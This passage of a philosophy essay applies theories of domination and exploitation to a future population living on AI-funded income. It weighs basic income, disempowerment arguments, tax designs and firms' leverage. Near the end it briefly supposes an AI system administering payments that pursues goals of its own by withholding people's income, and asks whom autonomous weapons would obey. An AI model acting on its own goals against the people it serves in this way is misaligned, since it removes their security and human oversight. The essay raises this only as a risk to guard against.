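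Since no protection is perfect, republicans need to say how much is enough. Pettit proposes the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Anna can do this with the clerk at the pension office. Ben fails the test even if he feels no fear and looks everyone in the eye, because he still has reason to be afraid.

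### Lovett's conditions beside Goodin's

Lovett gave a more detailed account in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He argued that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. His three conditions (dependency, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness) overlap a great deal with Goodin's four.

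| Goodin | Lovett | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Dependency, measured by the cost of leaving | Lovett sets no threshold, so a niece who would hate to lose her skiing holidays depends on her uncle to some degree |
| One particular provider | Also part of dependency | Other providers help only if moving to them is affordable |
| Asymmetry | Imbalance of power | Goodin compares what each side can do to the other as provider and dependent; Lovett's power can also be a power to threaten violence |
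| Discretion | Arbitrariness | Lovett requires rules that work in practice and that everyone concerned knows about |

Lovett combines need and the lack of another source into a single cost of leaving, much as the household calculation did. This works well for the niece's case, but we lose Goodin's way of identifying which cases call for public action.

Lovett's account of discretion seems better than Goodin's. On a narrow reading of Goodin's list, Robodebt's victims were safe from exploitation, because the department had no legal discretion to average their incomes. By Lovett's standard, the department's power was arbitrary the whole time. The power of the British officials with the secret manual was also arbitrary, however faithfully they followed it.

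Lovett's account also covers people who don't depend on anyone for a resource. A gang leader who supplies nothing can still dominate a family that can't afford to leave the neighbourhood. Goodin's list covers this case only if safety counts as a resource that the gang leader supplies, which is a strange way to describe someone who is threatening the family.

Ben also meets all three of Lovett's conditions, which describe nearly the same facts about him as Goodin's do. Goodin concludes that the patron could exploit Ben, while Lovett concludes that the patron already dominates him.

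### Domination for gain

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, builds on Goodin but reaches a different theory. He holds that one person exploits another when they are in a systematic relationship and the first uses the second's vulnerability to get a net benefit. He illustrates the relevant kind of vulnerability by imagining people stuck at different depths in a pit prone to mudslides. Someone near the bottom is vulnerable to mud even if nobody has power over her. If a person higher up has a rope and could easily throw it to her, she becomes vulnerable to him too.

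Vrousalis gives conditions that are together enough for one person to be vulnerable to another in this way. She lacks something she needs, she can get it only from him, and he has the discretion to withhold it. He attributes the same three conditions to Goodin. They differ from Goodin's list in several respects:

- **Need** is broader. It covers whatever a person requires to flourish, so it doesn't stop at a decent minimum.
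- **The sole source** is the same as in Goodin, and faces the same difficulty with workers who can choose among employers but can't avoid all of them.
- **Discretion** helps to make someone vulnerable, but Vrousalis denies that exploitation requires it. He sees no contradiction in the idea of someone who is forced to exploit.
- **Asymmetry** is missing. Vrousalis brings in inequality later, by holding that economic power over someone requires being wealthier than she is.

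The point about discretion is fair. Suppose a farm manager has strict orders to pay a hungry migrant almost nothing, and will lose his own job if he pays more. The manager has no discretion, but it would be odd to tell the migrant that nobody is exploiting her. Goodin could answer that the owner who gave the orders has the discretion. That works unless the owner is also under pressure, for example from competitors who would drive him out of business if he paid more. Then nobody may have much choice, and Goodin's condition fails even though the migrant is no better off.

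Leaving out asymmetry is less convincing. The two farmers in the dry valley would each be vulnerable to the other, and Vrousalis's three conditions alone give no reason to think that this protects either of them. His wealth test doesn't fully solve this problem, because under that test the shopkeeper in the blizzard would have no economic power over a richer customer.

For Vrousalis, A dominates B if A takes advantage of his power over B in a way that disrespects her. Mere power isn't enough, he says, "as any parent or lover knows". Roughly, treatment is respectful if the people involved could openly discuss the reasons for it without anyone having cause for shame. "I pay your rent because I like you" passes this test fairly easily, but "You'll work this weekend because you can't pay the rent without me" fails it. Exploitation is domination that makes the dominating party richer, so a patron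 who never takes advantage of Ben neither dominates nor exploits him. Vrousalis directly contradicts Pettit and Lovett on this point.

But a provider can take advantage of someone without making a threat or even a request. Vrousalis mentions a playground bully who never has to hit anyone because the other children obey him in advance. Suppose Ben mows his patron's lawn every Saturday because he is afraid of seeming ungrateful. The patron never asked him to, and thinks Ben likes gardening. Vrousalis holds that people can exploit others without knowing it. In his example, a poor man has to sell an expensive coat to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire, offers very little, and gets the coat. By the same reasoning, the patron may be exploiting Ben.

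Ferguson's theory in *The Paradox of Exploitation* (2013) is too narrow for Ben's case. It requires an exploiter to believe, correctly, that the conditions for exploitation hold. One of these conditions is that an earlier, unrectified violation of property rights weakened the other party's bargaining position. If Ben came to need money through bad luck and nobody had ever violated his rights, the theory implies that the patron could demand any number of weekends without exploiting him.

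Ferguson wants that requirement because he thinks exploitation has to be unfair, and that Goodin never properly explained the unfairness. Vrousalis, by contrast, says that exploitation can be fair. In his 2018 survey, *Exploitation: A primer*, he uses a version of the fable about an ant who works all summer and a grasshopper who doesn't. In winter the grasshopper is at a welfare level of 2 and the ant is at 3. The ant sells him food at a very high price, which brings the grasshopper to 3 and the ant to 12. The ant still has less than he deserves compared with the grasshopper, so the distribution may be fair. Vrousalis thinks the ant exploits the grasshopper anyway, by preying on someone weak when he could have helped without making himself worse off. Goodin needn't disagree, because he thinks the unfairness lies in how the stronger party treats the weaker one, not in who ends up with how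 much.

The survey also offers a test for telling good uses of power from bad ones. Doctors and teachers have power over patients and students, but they succeed by helping them to act for reasons unrelated to that power, such as health or knowledge. A boss or a bully gets people to act because of the power itself. Suppose the patron tells Ben to see a dentist. This is fine if Ben goes because his tooth hurts, but less clearly so if he goes because he is afraid to ignore advice from the man who pays his rent.

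This is a sensible test, but an outsider can rarely apply it. Ben himself might not know whether he mows the lawn out of friendship or fear. A legislature can't learn this about every patron and dependent in the country, but it can find out who controls the money and what else people could live on. So even if Vrousalis is right about what domination is, Goodin's conditions are more practical for institutions to use.

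### How much probability matters

In "Freedom from Fear" (2007), Goodin and the philosopher Frank Jackson opposed the republican view of freedom and argued that people are unfree in proportion to the likelihood that someone will interfere with them. On their view, if the patron almost certainly won't interfere with Ben, then Ben is almost entirely free as far as the patron is concerned.

This view is attractive mainly because it doesn't imply that domination is everywhere. Gerald Gaus imagined a general who could launch a missile at any time. Everyone else is less secure because of him, but Gaus found it hard to believe that they are all less free. Thomas Simpson went further and argued that republican freedom is impossible. Any large enough group of citizens could together overpower whatever legal protection a person has, so if the ability to interfere is enough for domination, she can never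 escape it. Lovett and Pettit wrote their paper to rebut him.

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit gives his best-known argument against relying on probability, which is about ingratiation. Suppose the patron might cut Ben off, and Ben makes this less likely by flattering the patron. If freedom depends on the probability of interference, Ben's flattery has made him freer. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because having to charm someone to get your way shows that you aren't free.

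Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who also understand freedom as the absence of interference, have a good reply, which is to count the combinations of things that a person can do together. Ben can insult his patron or pay next month's rent, but he probably can't do both. Flattery doesn't remove this limit, because a man who has to keep flattering his patron can't both stop and keep his income. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that whether a kind master's slave is unfree then depends on likelihood and empirical fact. Pettit wants the slave's unfreedom to follow from the master's power alone.

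Lovett and Pettit deny that they ignore probability. They want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible in each situation that could arise, however unlikely the situation is. An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from making interference unlikely overall. The chance that a provider stops the money for bad reasons is the chance that he wants to, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. Ben's patron has a 1% chance of wanting to in a given year, and nothing would stop him, so Ben's risk is 1% × 100% = 1%. If Anna has a spiteful clerk with a 20% chance of wanting to stop her pension, but rules and appeals defeat 95% of such attempts, her risk is 20% × 5% = 1%.

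Goodin and Jackson would have to rate Ben and Anna as equally free in this respect. Lovett and Pettit would compare the second figure in each product and conclude that Anna is much better protected. They seem right about daily life, since Anna can afford to ignore the clerk's moods and Ben has to pay attention to his patron's. Goodin and Jackson are right that both have the same chance of losing the money. A policymaker doesn't have to choose between the two views. Laws can do little to make people kinder, but they can do a lot to limit what unkind people get away with, which lowers the second figure and therefore the product.

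The real disagreement is about a patron who would keep paying whatever Ben did. Ben could insult him and still pay the rent, so Carter and Kramer would consider Ben free, while Pettit would say that he still lived by another man's permission. This case seems fairly unimportant, because few patrons are like that and Ben could not know whether his was.

### A 1% chance of turning

Suppose a kind patron has a 1% chance each year of becoming willing to use his power, whatever happened in earlier years. The risk in any one year is small, but the chance that he stays kind for thirty years is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A man who lives on this patron's money from age forty to seventy therefore has about a 26% chance of facing a patron who is willing to use his power.

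Ben's ten good years don't tell him very much about which kind of patron he has:

| Yearly chance of turning | Chance of ten good years | Chance of turning within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 26% |
| 5% | 60% | 79% |

Even a patron with a 5% chance each year of starting to behave badly would usually behave well for ten years. Ben's experience makes the last row less likely than it was at the start, but it is little help in telling the first row from the second, and the two differ enormously over thirty years.

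In the 1% row, all sides have reason to be concerned. Goodin can point to a substantial risk of exploitation, and anyone who measures freedom by probability should find Ben much less free over a lifetime than over a year. They disagree about the 0.01% row, where someone who measures freedom by probability would say that Ben has almost nothing to worry about, but Pettit would give the same verdict as before.

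"Turning" has to mean that the patron decides to use his power. If he died or went bankrupt, Ben would be just as poor, but that would not give anyone leverage over him.

The number of people who depend on the same patron also matters. Suppose any patron has a 1% chance each year of turning on those who depend on him. If a million people each depended on a different patron, about 10,000 of them would lose their patron's goodwill in a typical year, and the rest could perhaps help them. If the million all depended on one patron, nothing would happen in most years, but there would be a 26% chance that he turned on everyone at once within thirty years. Each person's own probability is the same in both cases, so a measure of freedom based only on individual probabilities misses this difference.

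A patron who is almost certain to go on paying would also give up very little by committing himself to it, for example by buying Ben an annuity that neither of them can cancel. He might reasonably refuse because he could need the money himself one day. But if he can afford the annuity and still prefers to decide each month whether to pay, then on Goodin's principle he is leaving Ben exposed for no good reason, however kind he is.

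### Evidence from people who live without paid work

Philosophers can say what is wrong with living at someone's mercy without being able to say how it affects people. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) come closer to describing its effects in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. In September 2026, these Google DeepMind researchers reviewed studies of people who don't work or don't need to, to learn what a future with much less paid work might be like. They searched the literature in several rounds and gave priority to meta-analyses, studies that follow people over time, and natural experiments such as plant closures. They used their own judgment to choose and interpret the studies, and they don't claim to have covered everything.

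Their strongest evidence is about involuntary job loss. Plant closures are useful to study because a whole workforce loses its jobs at once, so a worker's own poor health is unlikely to be the reason. In a Danish study, mortality among displaced workers was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, although Denmark has a robust welfare state. Another study found that closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work. These large effects are evidence of how much people can lose when an employer withdraws, which bears on need and on the lack of another source, but not of whether the employer had taken advantage of anyone before that.

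More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to reviews of several large surveys that follow people over time. One study found that wellbeing changed little for about 70% of retirees, declined and then recovered for about 25%, and steadily improved for about 5%. It included only people who survived roughly eight years into retirement, which may make the results look too positive. Between 20% and 30% of workers feel that they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental wellbeing than people who chose to, even after researchers adjust for health and income.

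Many retirees are in Anna's position, so living on money that others provide doesn't have to make people miserable. The legal security of their pensions might explain this, but retirees also differ from the unemployed in age and in what other people expect of them. In a German study, unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age. Chan and colleagues attribute this to social norms, under which pensioners, unlike unemployed people, are seen as having earned their rest. Part of the relief might also come from no longer having to convince an official that one is looking for work. That would be evidence about discretion, but the review doesn't separate the two explanations.

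The findings closest to Ben's situation are about marriage. One study found that financial independence allowed women to leave unhappy marriages but did not increase divorce among women who were satisfied with theirs, as we would expect if alternatives protect people mainly when they need to leave. When people divorce after fifty, living standards fall by an average of 45% for women and 21% for men, so the wives had much more to lose financially by leaving. But neither finding shows how many husbands used that advantage, or what they got with it. A satisfied wife with no money of her own would count as doing well in a wellbeing survey, but Pettit would still say that her husband dominates her.

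Chan and colleagues discuss much of this under agency and choice, which covers both whether people chose to stop working and whether they can leave or stand up to whoever supports them. The evidence on the first is much better. A woman may gladly give up her job and then find that she can't refuse her husband anything, while a man may hate losing his job but be secure on a statutory benefit. To learn about exploitation, researchers would have to compare people with similar incomes whose providers have different amounts of discretion, and ask what each would put up with to keep the money. Their review left out studies of basic income, whose participants mostly still work or need to.

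Its one example of a whole population with a generous provider is the Gulf States. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs were secure and well paid, and across Arab countries public employees reported being happier than private ones. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move their citizens into private jobs and cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often responded by restricting civic life and increasing repression. The earlier happiness surveys gave no sign of this risk because they measured how people felt about the arrangement, not what they could do if the government changed it.

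## Would people supported by AI wealth meet the conditions?

Most people in late 2026 still live on their own or a relative's wages, so a population supported by AI wealth is still only a possible future. In November, 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had jobs and 6.9 million, or 4.0% of the labor force, were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official figures.

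Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The workforce shrank by about 178,000, and hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. But one economist called the figures "awesomely strong", since most people who want work already have it, and investment in AI was helping to create manufacturing jobs.

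Healthy employment figures don't rule out a sharp change later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people might lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover. It presents a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

The heads of AI companies now discuss income support openly. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term support. He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, though he would much rather prevent lasting job losses. A companion page from Anthropic, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions basic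 income only for the worst of three scenarios. The company proposes measures such as training grants and wage insurance at 5% unemployment, and mainly larger unemployment benefits at 10%. US unemployment is still below 5%.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has moved away from cash payments. In May 2026 he said fixed payments alone would not be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). He preferred "universal basic compute", a share of the computing power that runs AI, or public funds that would give citizens a stake in AI wealth. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". None of these statements commits anyone to pay, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's own ideas as "early and exploratory".

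### A base case

Suppose that in some rich democracy AI does most of the work that people once did for pay. Clara used to be an accountant, and the best job she could get now would pay $5,000 a year. Like every other adult, she receives $40,000 a year from the government under a statute. Nearly all the money comes from taxes on four AI firms. The country still holds free elections, and Clara owns no shares or land. (All these figures are invented.)

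Clara's position is more like Anna's than Ben's, because a law fixes her payment and no official can stop it out of spite. But Anna lives in a country where most people work.

### Need in a rich economy

Clara lives comfortably, but she still needs food and housing, just as Ben does while his patron is paying. Abundance would end her reliance on the payment only if she could meet those needs without it.

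Knight reports that Musk has said there will be no poverty in the future "and so no need to save money". On Goodin's analysis this is poor advice, since savings are one of the few things Clara could live on if the payments stopped. Cheap goods would make savings more useful. If a basic living costs $15,000 a year, $30,000 lasts two years, but it would last twenty years if AI cut the cost to $1,500.

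Not everything would necessarily become cheap, either. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might then cost almost nothing while rent and heating became unaffordable. If Clara's basic living costs tripled to $45,000, she would be in need even though nobody had cut her payment, and she would depend on lawmakers to raise it.

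Access to AI may also become a need. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's policy paper treats it as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in this view, but that doesn't make it wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI helps write and interpret laws, the law may become too complicated for people to deal with unaided, much as many already need a lawyer. This would make AI a societal need in David Miller's sense. Clara would then need the firms' products to understand her rights to her income, as well as their taxes to fund it.

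### Fewer places to turn

If the payment stopped, Clara would have $5,000 a year. She would lose $25,000 above the $15,000 floor and $10,000 below it. With the weights from the earlier numerical example, her weighted loss would be $55,000. The household in that example stood to lose $30,000.

She receives one payment from one treasury, so the four firms do not give her four alternatives. Having several firms protects the treasury, which could lose one and still collect from the rest.

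Some people will probably go on paying for human company and skill, and Clara might find work as a teacher. The Intelligence Curse's *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, part of a 2025 series of essays, introduces an argument, taken up in a later chapter, that people may well want human teachers but nobody with money will have an incentive to fund schools. This seems too strong for the base case, since parents could pay a teacher out of their own $40,000. But her wages would then come from the same source as her own payment. A barber with two hundred customers, like Adam Smith's tradesman, normally doesn't depend on any one of them. If all two hundred live on the transfer, though, he loses his customers and his own payment in the same month when the transfer stops.

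For the same reason, people could not rely on relatives unless those relatives owned property. Emigration may not help much either. The Intelligence Curse predicts fewer openings for immigrants, because countries admit them mainly for the economic value of their work. The main exception would be people who already owned substantial capital when AI replaced labour. According to the essays, they would keep a permanent advantage over everyone else.

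### Who could stop the money

Whether the base case meets Goodin's discretion condition depends on how the money gets from the firms to Clara. Under a tax statute, no firm can decide to stop supporting her, but under a voluntary scheme any firm could. In June 2026 President Donald Trump spoke of AI firms "giving back something to the public" and added, "I think they'll do that", according to Fortune (2026). If the public's income depended on whether they did, the firms would be in the position of Ben's patron.

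In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI imagine a fairly stable version of this, which they call a "philanthropic equilibrium". The owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and each cooperates only with owners who make an annual transfer to everyone else. An owner who stopped giving would lose the others' cooperation. But the owners could renegotiate the arrangement among themselves, and the public would have no part in the talks. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

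Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and it has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme. That money isn't meant as income support, and divided among the 6.9 million unemployed Americans, it would come to about $51 each. Anthropic also writes that firms voluntarily retraining workers instead of dismissing them can't replace a government response that holds companies to the same standard. This reasoning applies even more strongly to the money people live on.

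A statute moves the discretion to the legislature, which can change the rule. In the base case, the legislature also has to worry about the firms. The Intelligence Curse reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich states could withstand a dispute with their largest companies. But a firm that supplied a quarter of all revenue could demand a lot by threatening to leave. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by moving their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The Intelligence Curse adds that a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income might fall behind states that did not.

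Amodei, whose company would be one of the payers, shares some of this concern. He cites the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as cases of firms capturing the state or coming to resemble one, and he argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of powerful AI. Still, the firms would need things from the state too, such as courts, electricity and permission to build. They and the government would depend on each other, like the two farmers in the dry valley, but it is less clear what either would need from Clara.

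### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* both argue that she would have very little to bargain with. The argument of the first runs roughly as follows:

1. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and firms have relied on people as workers and customers.
2. This gave states and firms reasons to serve people that did not depend on kindness. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.
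3. AI could supply the work, the profits to tax and much of the security apparatus.
4. States and firms would then have less reason to serve people, even if elections and consumer choice continued.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the second step because no society has ever had to do without it. They also point out that redistribution doesn't solve the problem. If the state taxes AI to support everybody, people lose their economic influence over the state, and the state gains economic leverage over them. In Goodin's terms, such a scheme meets people's needs by creating an asymmetrical dependency.

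The Intelligence Curse puts more weight on incentives. It argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. For example, Silicon Valley companies have done their programmers' laundry and fed them meals by a Michelin-starred chef, presumably to keep them from joining a competitor. The companies would have no reason to offer these perks if they no longer needed programmers.

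A rough calculation shows how much leverage people could lose. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a tenth of workers went on strike and output fell by the amount of their pay, the country would lose about 6% of its output. If labour's share in the base case were 3%, a strike by every worker would reduce output by 3%, half as much. The real loss from a strike today is probably larger than this calculation suggests, because machines stand idle when their operators leave, whereas in the base case most machines would keep running.

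Losing customers like Clara is a real concern for any single business, but it gives the four firms much less reason to support the public as a group. Some people think firms would still need her as a customer. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs no longer put money in consumers' hands, something else will have to sustain demand.

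Suppose the firms together pay $100 billion in tax, the government hands it out, and people spend all of it on the firms' products, which cost $30 billion to make. The firms get their $100 billion back but are $30 billion worse off than if they had paid nothing and made nothing for these customers. Each firm would benefit if the *other* three funded its customers, but the four gain nothing as a group. Ford's argument applies better to the transition. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and a company that had built its factories for a mass market could lose a lot of money if that market disappeared quickly. Later, it could build for other companies, governments and the very rich.

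Losing military and administrative leverage may matter more than losing the ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and that these people can refuse orders. They come from the population the government wants to control, which limits how badly it can treat that population. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a government would need fewer such people and could also predict and stop protests more easily.

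None of this proves that support would end. The second step of the argument is about history, and incentives explain only part of that history. The Intelligence Curse also credits the Enlightenment and growing wealth with making states care more about their people, and accepts that culture and institutions can resist incentives for some time. Its main analogy is the oil-rich state, but some oil-rich states have provided good public services while others have neglected their people. The two works establish only that the base case meets the asymmetry condition.

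### The old and the disabled already live on transfers

Trammell and Ho suggest the worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. These people can't threaten to strike either, and the transfers could in principle continue indefinitely.

Trammell and Ho also argue that support for the poor can be stable even if the poor play no part in enforcing it. If a rich man cheats on his taxes today, other taxpayers in effect organise against him by funding the courts that make him pay. They keep paying their own taxes because the same courts would pursue them if they stopped.

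This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a group must be productive to receive support. Nor is it about a tiny minority. With 59.3% of American adults in work, about two in five have no job, and they live on pensions, spouses, savings and benefits. But the people who pay for the elderly today have reasons that might not carry over to the base case:

- **They expect to be old themselves.** A worker who votes to cut pensions is cutting her own. The owner of an AI firm does not expect to end up like Clara.
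- **They have old parents.** If the state stopped paying, many workers would have to pay themselves.
- **They think pensioners have earned the money.** The social norm that seems to make retirees happier than the unemployed also protects their income. It might protect Clara, who worked for years, better than her children, who never had the chance to.

So pensioners have allies who can strike, quit and withhold taxes on their behalf. Many of the people who protest against pension cuts in France and Greece are workers. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, few such allies would be left. The taxpayers who police one another would be four firms and their owners, who could more easily agree to stop paying than millions of people could.

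Two changes work in Clara's favour. First, dependants would be the majority. No party could easily win an election by promising to cut most voters' income, so dependants would have far more electoral power than disabled people have now. Second, supporting them might be cheap. If AI made output ten times as large while the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of that output. The Intelligence Curse accepts that abundance could reduce the harm, but argues that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. A government that fears its rivals might want to spend that tenth on data centres and drones.

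A great deal then depends on the vote, and its value depends on the institutions that make the loser leave office. Suppose a government in the base case loses an election and refuses to go. Today it would have to worry that soldiers would disobey, officials would stay at home and a general strike would stop the economy. If AI did most of these jobs, the outcome would depend on whom the AI systems obeyed. Because of this risk, Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons respond to courts and legislatures rather than follow orders blindly, and that governments never use fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens. Clara's vote would still be worth a lot if rules like these held, but it might be worth very little otherwise, even if regular elections continued.

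Even if Trammell and Ho are right that the transfers would last, Clara's dependency could still meet the asymmetry condition. Ben's patron has paid for ten years, and might pay for another thirty, without Ben gaining any power over him. The example of the elderly is evidence about how likely a provider is to behave badly, but much weaker evidence about what people could do if the provider did.

Clara's labour is worth almost nothing, so the obvious thing to gain by exploiting her is her vote. Without a vote, she would face something closer to abandonment, with her payment slowly falling behind the cost of living because nobody with power has a reason to raise it. The Intelligence Curse mostly predicts this kind of neglect, which may be worse for her than exploitation, although Goodin's four conditions are less useful for detecting it.

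### A voter, a customer and a foreigner

Clara may also depend on the AI firms as a customer. Suppose one gives her free medical advice, lessons for her children and help with official letters. Now consider Grace, who lives in a poor country with no AI industry. She kept the books for small companies abroad until they switched to AI.

| Position | Other sources | Who has discretion | What she can withhold |
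|---|---|---|---|
| Clara as a citizen | Very few, if wages have collapsed | The legislature, under pressure from the firms | Her vote |
| Clara as a customer | Rival services, if they are really independent | The firm | Her custom and her data |
| Grace | Very few | Foreign firms and governments | Almost nothing |

As a customer, Clara has no statute to rely on. The firm can change the service, limit it or start charging for it. But if three other firms offer something similar, she can leave, and Goodin's third condition isn't met. Her protection is weaker if all the services run on the same model, or if one firm holds ten years of her medical history and won't transfer it.

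Because she pays nothing, the firm loses little when she leaves, perhaps some advertising income and some data, though it would notice if a million people left. The firm is unlikely to ask her for a personal favour, but it could take advantage of her by having the service recommend clinics or schools that pay for referrals, and she might never know. Universal basic compute could put a whole population in this position if a single firm supplied the computing power. Even if the law guaranteed each person a fixed amount, the firm might decide what they could do with it.

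Grace is in the worst position of the three. She can't vote in the country that taxes the firms, and the schemes AI companies discuss are mostly for that country's citizens. Altman's public funds would give citizens a stake, and Anthropic says its framework focuses on the United States because it is an American company, though it hopes the principles will apply more widely. Any support Grace received from abroad would probably be aid, which foreign voters and donors can stop without breaking any law she could enforce.

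Irwin and colleagues propose something better for countries like Grace's. They distinguish a "Compute North", which has the advanced chips, from a "Compute South", which has to rent them, and recommend that governments tax AI where people use it. A "token tax" would add a percentage to the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10%, one dollar of final use would bring in ten cents. Because the tax goes to the country where the customer is, Grace's government would have its own legal claim to the revenue and would not need to ask for aid.

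The amount might be small, though, because people in Grace's country are poor. If 50 million of them each spent $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $100 million, or $2 per person. The firms could also threaten to withdraw from a market worth so little to them, and Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes. A token tax seems more useful as a modest source of revenue that others don't control than as something Grace could live on.

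Grace's government might hope to get a share of the wealth by agreement. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI's benefits among its members, try to bring them to developing countries, and make it steadily less attractive to stay outside. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. This may be a good use of leverage, especially if Grace lives under a dictator who would otherwise get the technology. But the coalition would still set the terms on which her country could join, and if her rulers refused, Grace would bear much of the harm from a decision she had no say in.

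### If AI systems decide who gets what

So far people have decided who gets the money, even if machines produced it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more administration to AI as well, since it can work around the clock and apply a policy more consistently than human officials. An AI system that faithfully followed the statute would have no favourites and take no bribes. This could be an improvement for Anna, who sometimes deals with a spiteful clerk.

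But the discretion would move to whoever gave the system its instructions, as it moved to the designers of Robodebt. Clerks can also protect people. Today, a minister who wanted to punish his critics by stopping their payments would need many officials to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a newspaper. With an obedient AI system, he might need only a few people.

AI could also remove one of the main protections that recipients now get from being so numerous. A legislature can threaten all recipients together, but it can't easily find out what each has said and adjust each payment accordingly. Amodei warns that AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. A government that combined this ability with control over payments could make individual demands of millions of people, as the patron does of Ben.

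Eventually, even the people in charge might not understand the system's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI decisions could become too complex for people to review without more AI. It may then be hard to say who has discretion. If the system has goals of its own and can get something from Clara by withholding her income, it is a provider much like the patron. If it simply makes a mistake, she has the same problem as the Australians with false debts, and there may be nobody who can explain the mistake to her.

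Amodei suggests that anyone the government acts against should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. With such help, Australian claimants could probably have worked out in minutes how the department had calculated their debts. Clara's AI adviser would be less useful to her if it came from the same firm as the system that had stopped her payment, or if no court would hear her case before her rent was due.

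## Legal guarantees and independent funds

Since Clara has so little to withhold, she needs a payment that nobody can easily stop. Most proposals for such a payment start with a universal basic income, which republican philosophers have debated for nearly twenty years.

### Whom a basic income protects people from

Cockburn reports that Pettit defended a basic income in 2007 as a protection against domination. A worker who could live on the payment could refuse her employer's demands, and since everyone would get it, she wouldn't have to please an official either. Carole Pateman thought a basic income would particularly benefit women. She had earlier observed that many women could choose only between depending on a patriarchal family and a paternalistic state. A payment in a woman's own name, which continued whoever she lived with, would give her husband and the welfare office less power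 over her.

Gourevitch replied that people would still need employers for the satisfactions of work itself, and concluded that workers need more control over the means of production. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, makes a similar complaint about automation. A basic income still leaves executives to decide which warehouse tasks to automate and whether shoppers scan their own groceries. It may encourage them to automate faster, because the state will support the people they lay off. Liu prefers stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries.

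Control over work would do little for Clara, whose labour is worth $5,000 a year. But Liu's point matters a great deal for the years before labour loses that much value, when workers could still use strikes to bargain for a secure income. They would have much less to bargain with later.

Another objection is that a basic income makes everyone depend on whoever pays it. Gøsta Esping-Andersen, a sociologist who studied welfare states, wrote of universal provision: "All benefit; all are dependent; and all will presumably feel obliged to pay." The last part doesn't hold in Clara's country, where four firms pay nearly everything and almost everybody else only receives. Pettit responds to worries about state power by arguing that a government doesn't dominate citizens who share equally in controlling it, which is reasonable as long as they do share control.

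The conditions that make a basic income easier to fund may also make it less secure. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) models an economy in which AI creates no new jobs and estimates when AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP. AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation if the government collected 15% of the returns on AI capital, and about three times as productive if it collected a third. The threshold also falls when a few firms dominate the market, because their larger profits give the government more to collect. So a basic income is easiest to fund in a market where the government can least risk a dispute with any one firm. The model shows when the payment would be affordable, but it assumes that the government keeps making it.

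### What each guarantee closes

Discretion can lie with the official who decides a case, the agency that interprets the rule, the body that can change it, or the party that controls the money. No single legal device removes discretion from all four.

| Design | Discretion it closes | Discretion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional eligibility | Most of the official's | The agency's say over who counts as a resident; the rule; the money |
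| Automatic payment | The official's power to delay or refuse a claim | The agency's choices in designing the system; the rule; the money |
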